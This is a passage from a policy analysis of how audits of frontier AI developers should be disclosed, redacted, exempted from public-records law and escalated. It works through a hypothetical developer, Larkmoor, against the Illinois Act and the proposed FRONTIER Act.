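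In Illinois the auditor might not have run the test, since the Act gives her access to materials and doesn't mention access to models. If she did run it, she could question Larkmoor's public claim, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Larkmoor could answer that it had made the claim reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under the Act.

An auditor who controls publication could repeat the test before telling anyone. Suppose she recruits 200 novices, and 35 of the 100 who use the model succeed, compared with 22 of the 100 who use a search engine. The gap is smaller than in March but harder to attribute to chance. Readers get a more accurate number in June, but by then Larkmoor's customers have relied for three months on a claim the auditor already doubted.

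None of the five arrangements guarantees that Larkmoor's competitors will hear about the biology result in time to check their own models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share information about risks and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own, but not with the public. Developers would send commercially sensitive details of how they train and deploy models only to the government.

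Under this plan the biology result would go to all three groups. The security weakness is harder to classify. Kolt and colleagues would share known vulnerabilities in a developer's software only with the government, but would share the results of attempts to break into its systems with experts and competitors too. The backup system might fit either category, depending on how the auditor found it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and someone would have to decide such cases before the findings showed Larkmoor's competitors how to copy its model.

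### Combining the positions

A law can combine parts of several positions. For example, it could require sending the full report to a supervisor, publishing a summary certified by the auditor, notifying the public whenever anyone withholds something, and releasing findings that the developer leaves uncorrected.

Giving the supervisor the full report lets someone outside Larkmoor act on the security weakness straight away. The supervisor can also see how the problems combine. Employees were using the newest model without review, a thief could have copied it, and it may help people make pathogens. Each problem makes the other two more serious, which readers of three separate notices might not realise.

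Kolt and colleagues write that the supervisor must protect secrets, understand the technical evidence, have the authority and staff to respond, and act impartially. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies could each receive the information relevant to its field. A hacker who broke into one agency would then steal less, but both agencies might miss that Larkmoor's security weakness involved the same model as the biology test. The risk of sending everything to one supervisor is that it may read the report and do nothing while outsiders assume it has the problem under control.

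The public would learn more from the certified summary than from a promise that the supervisor is dealing with the findings. For Larkmoor, the summary might read: "Staff skipped a promised review for 15 of 100 internal deployments. One security weakness remains uncorrected, and we have withheld the details. In a small test, the newest model gave more help with dangerous biology than Larkmoor has reported." Larkmoor couldn't reword this to sound favorable, because the auditor would have to certify any changes.

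She and Larkmoor might still agree on something vaguer, such as "some deployments did not follow the review process". A standard form would make that harder. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposed framework for federal law, Khan (2026) wants the rules for developers' own safety reports to specify which facts developers must report, in how much detail and how often. Someone would have to write a similar form for audits and revise it as models changed. Developers would also learn to improve the figures on the form without behaving more carefully. For example, if Larkmoor divided its reviewed deployments into smaller ones, 15 skipped reviews out of 100 could become 15 out of 300.

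A public notice of withheld material solves the simpler problem of readers not knowing whether a clean report means the auditor found nothing or the developer removed something. The supervisor would need to keep a register of notices and check their accuracy. It is difficult to decide how specific a notice should be. A notice that reads "Protection of model weights, uncorrected" shows a thief where to look. The word "Security" reveals much less, but nearly every audit will contain something sensitive about security, so readers may soon ignore it.

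Releasing uncorrected findings puts pressure even on a developer that can tolerate a critical summary. After 30 May, the supervisor could announce that Larkmoor had missed its deadline for fixing a weakness in the protection of its weights, without mentioning the backup system. But the more detail the March summary includes, the less Larkmoor loses by missing the deadline. A drafter who wants both a frank summary and an effective deadline has to hold back some information for the later release, such as how long Larkmoor had known about the weakness, or set a fine for missing the deadline.

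Somebody also has to check repairs between annual audits. An internal audit department that reports to the board could do this, and Gomez and colleagues describe such departments as standard at listed companies and financial firms. Larkmoor's internal auditors could check every month whether employees had stopped using the backup system, and the outside auditor could then verify their work. An in-house team keeps sensitive information inside the company, but Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders have more reason to doubt its independence than an outside firm's.

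The supervisor also has a conflict of interest. It has known about the weakness since 1 March, so announcing in June that Larkmoor hasn't fixed it would reveal that the supervisor didn't get it fixed. It could avoid that embarrassment by accepting a poor repair.

Publishing the auditor's opinion of the repair would make this harder. The FRONTIER Act already requires such an opinion for the largest developers. Larkmoor would have until 15 March to give the auditor its planned response, and she would then have seven days to judge whether it was adequate. Under the bill, her opinion goes to the government but isn't made public. If a law required publication, an auditor paid by Larkmoor might be tempted to soften her opinion.

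### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Larkmoor could replace her next year with someone easier to satisfy. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the usual remedies. Rotation limits how long a friendly relationship can last, but each new auditor has to learn how the company works. If the supervisor selects the auditor, Larkmoor can't choose a lenient one, but a supervisor that dislikes Larkmoor could pick someone hostile. A supervisor that chooses badly will also find it awkward to admit that the audit was poor.

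Both remedies need auditors, and Khan argues that a meaningful supply doesn't exist yet. The shortage is worse for some of Larkmoor's problems than for others. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors can check governance with established methods, and ordinary security auditors can apply much of what they know to the systems around a model. Testing the model itself takes scarce AI safety specialists, and in this case biologists as well. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed auditor subcontract specialist work while staying responsible for all of it. An accounting firm could then hire a biosecurity group for the biology test, though several firms might rely on the same few people. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough auditors and how independent they are.

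Khan suggests the government could do the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors wouldn't depend on Larkmoor for their fees and could more easily use classified information about biological threats. But they would need experience that people mostly gain at companies like Larkmoor, and some would hope to return there, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. The public would also lose a separate check on the supervisor if the supervisor's colleagues wrote the report.

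Licensing changes an auditor's incentives as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It could keep the licence by proving that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This encourages auditors to be thorough, but also to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and Larkmoor's three problems would be easy to miss in a list of 60.

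### Whether the state keeps the full report

Khan recommends that developers file a confidential, unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator, so that the regulator can check what they left out of the public version. The same reasoning applies to audits, and the FRONTIER Act is consistent with it, while the Illinois Act isn't.

A drafter could also let officials read the report at Larkmoor's offices without taking a copy. Hackers couldn't then steal it from the government, and journalists couldn't get it through a records request. But if Larkmoor later faced a lawsuit, the state would depend on Larkmoor to produce an unaltered copy. Larkmoor could file a digital fingerprint of the report, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. This would expose tampering but wouldn't help an official who needed to reread the report during an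 emergency.

### Whether public-records law exposes it

Once the government holds a report, a journalist can obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applies. The FRONTIER Act exempts the assessments that licensed auditors send to the Under Secretary. The bill has no such exemption for the annual compliance audits, even though developers that redact those audits must give the Under Secretary the unredacted version.

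Officials could still refuse to release a compliance audit under the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Larkmoor's security weakness would probably qualify, since companies normally keep such things private. It is harder to predict whether the skipped reviews would qualify, and Larkmoor might have to argue in court that they are confidential business information. Drafters who want certainty could extend the bill's exemption to compliance audits, or they could leave those audits out if they think the general exemption protects legitimate secrets well enough. Leaving them out would give journalists a way to challenge excessive redactions.

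State law could expose the licensed assessments too. State attorneys general who opt in would receive them, but the bill's exemption covers only requests under the federal Act. A journalist could therefore ask a state for a report that the federal government had refused to release, and the answer would depend on that state's exemptions. Illinois specifically exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes in its possession, but only those from audits under its own Act. Congress could require states to keep the federal reports confidential as a condition of receiving them, but some states' public-records laws might then prevent their attorneys general from opting in.

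Exempting a report from public-records law lets officials refuse requests for it, but doesn't usually forbid them to publish it. If Illinois somehow obtained Larkmoor's full report, a worried official might still have some freedom to warn the public. A stricter law could make disclosure an offence, as British law generally does for confidential information that the UK's financial regulator holds. Larkmoor might be more willing to share information under such a law, but an official who thought the supervisor was ignoring a danger would risk prosecution for revealing it.

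### Who settles disputes over redactions

Suppose Larkmoor removes the number of skipped reviews, claiming it would reveal how the company uses AI in its research. The auditor disagrees. Under the FRONTIER Act, she couldn't herself ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction, and that process covers only the licensed assessments. If Larkmoor removed the number from its compliance audit, officials who thought the redaction unlawful might have to sue.

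Letting auditors, journalists and researchers complain would expose more bad redactions, but it would also lead to more complaints from people who couldn't know what the missing passage said. A drafter could limit outsiders to one complaint per report, or let them complain only if the auditor had publicly disagreed with a redaction.

Khan criticises OpenAI's proposed redaction rules as broad enough to cover almost anything, and wants an adjudicator for contested redactions. The supervisor could rule quickly and already has the full text, but it may want to hide a passage that shows its own mistakes. A judge would be more independent but slower, and would need expert advice on whether a paragraph about biology was dangerous.

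The law also has to specify what happens if nobody decides in time. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 30 days but doesn't specify what follows a missed deadline. OpenAI's plan has a similar gap, because a developer could release a new model if government testers ran out of time. Khan points out that the testing requirement would therefore be weakest when the testers were busiest. For redactions, either default could cause problems. If the passage stays hidden, Larkmoor benefits from making more redactions than the office can review. If it becomes public, an overworked office could release instructions that help someone make a weapon. Khan suggests a limited extension for model tests, which would also work for redactions, provided the supervisor couldn't keep renewing it.

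### What triggers early release

A law could require disclosure before the normal date if Larkmoor missed a deadline, suffered a serious incident or repeated a public claim that the auditor had found to be wrong. Someone would have to decide whether each event had happened. A missed deadline is the easiest to establish. An incident is harder, since Larkmoor will often be the first to know about it and may describe it as minor. A misleading claim is the hardest, because the biology test was too small to prove that Larkmoor was wrong.

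The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed auditor to report early to the government in several situations. The seven-day deadline for withdrawing a favourable finding also applies if she determines that the corrections she recommended are no longer enough, or that something Larkmoor told the government about its response has become inaccurate or misleading. If she determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, she must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These periods begin only when the auditor reaches a conclusion, so one who wanted to avoid a confrontation with Larkmoor could delay them by continuing to test. A law could instead start the periods when she first saw evidence of a problem, but the government would then receive more false alarms.

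A drafter also has to decide whether early reports to the government should go to the public early too. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days under a provisional order. Congressional committees would receive that order within three days, but the Secretary would be required to publish only a final order, which could follow weeks later. Customers would notice if Larkmoor's model were on public sale and disappeared, but if only employees could use it, outsiders might not learn that the government had stopped it.

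Announcing every provisional order would let outsiders judge whether the Secretary had acted reasonably, and would warn anyone the model might already have harmed. It would also damage Larkmoor's reputation before the company received a hearing, and might alert thieves while employees were still disconnecting the backup system. A drafter could set a shorter delay, such as a week, and let the Secretary extend it only by giving Congress a written reason.
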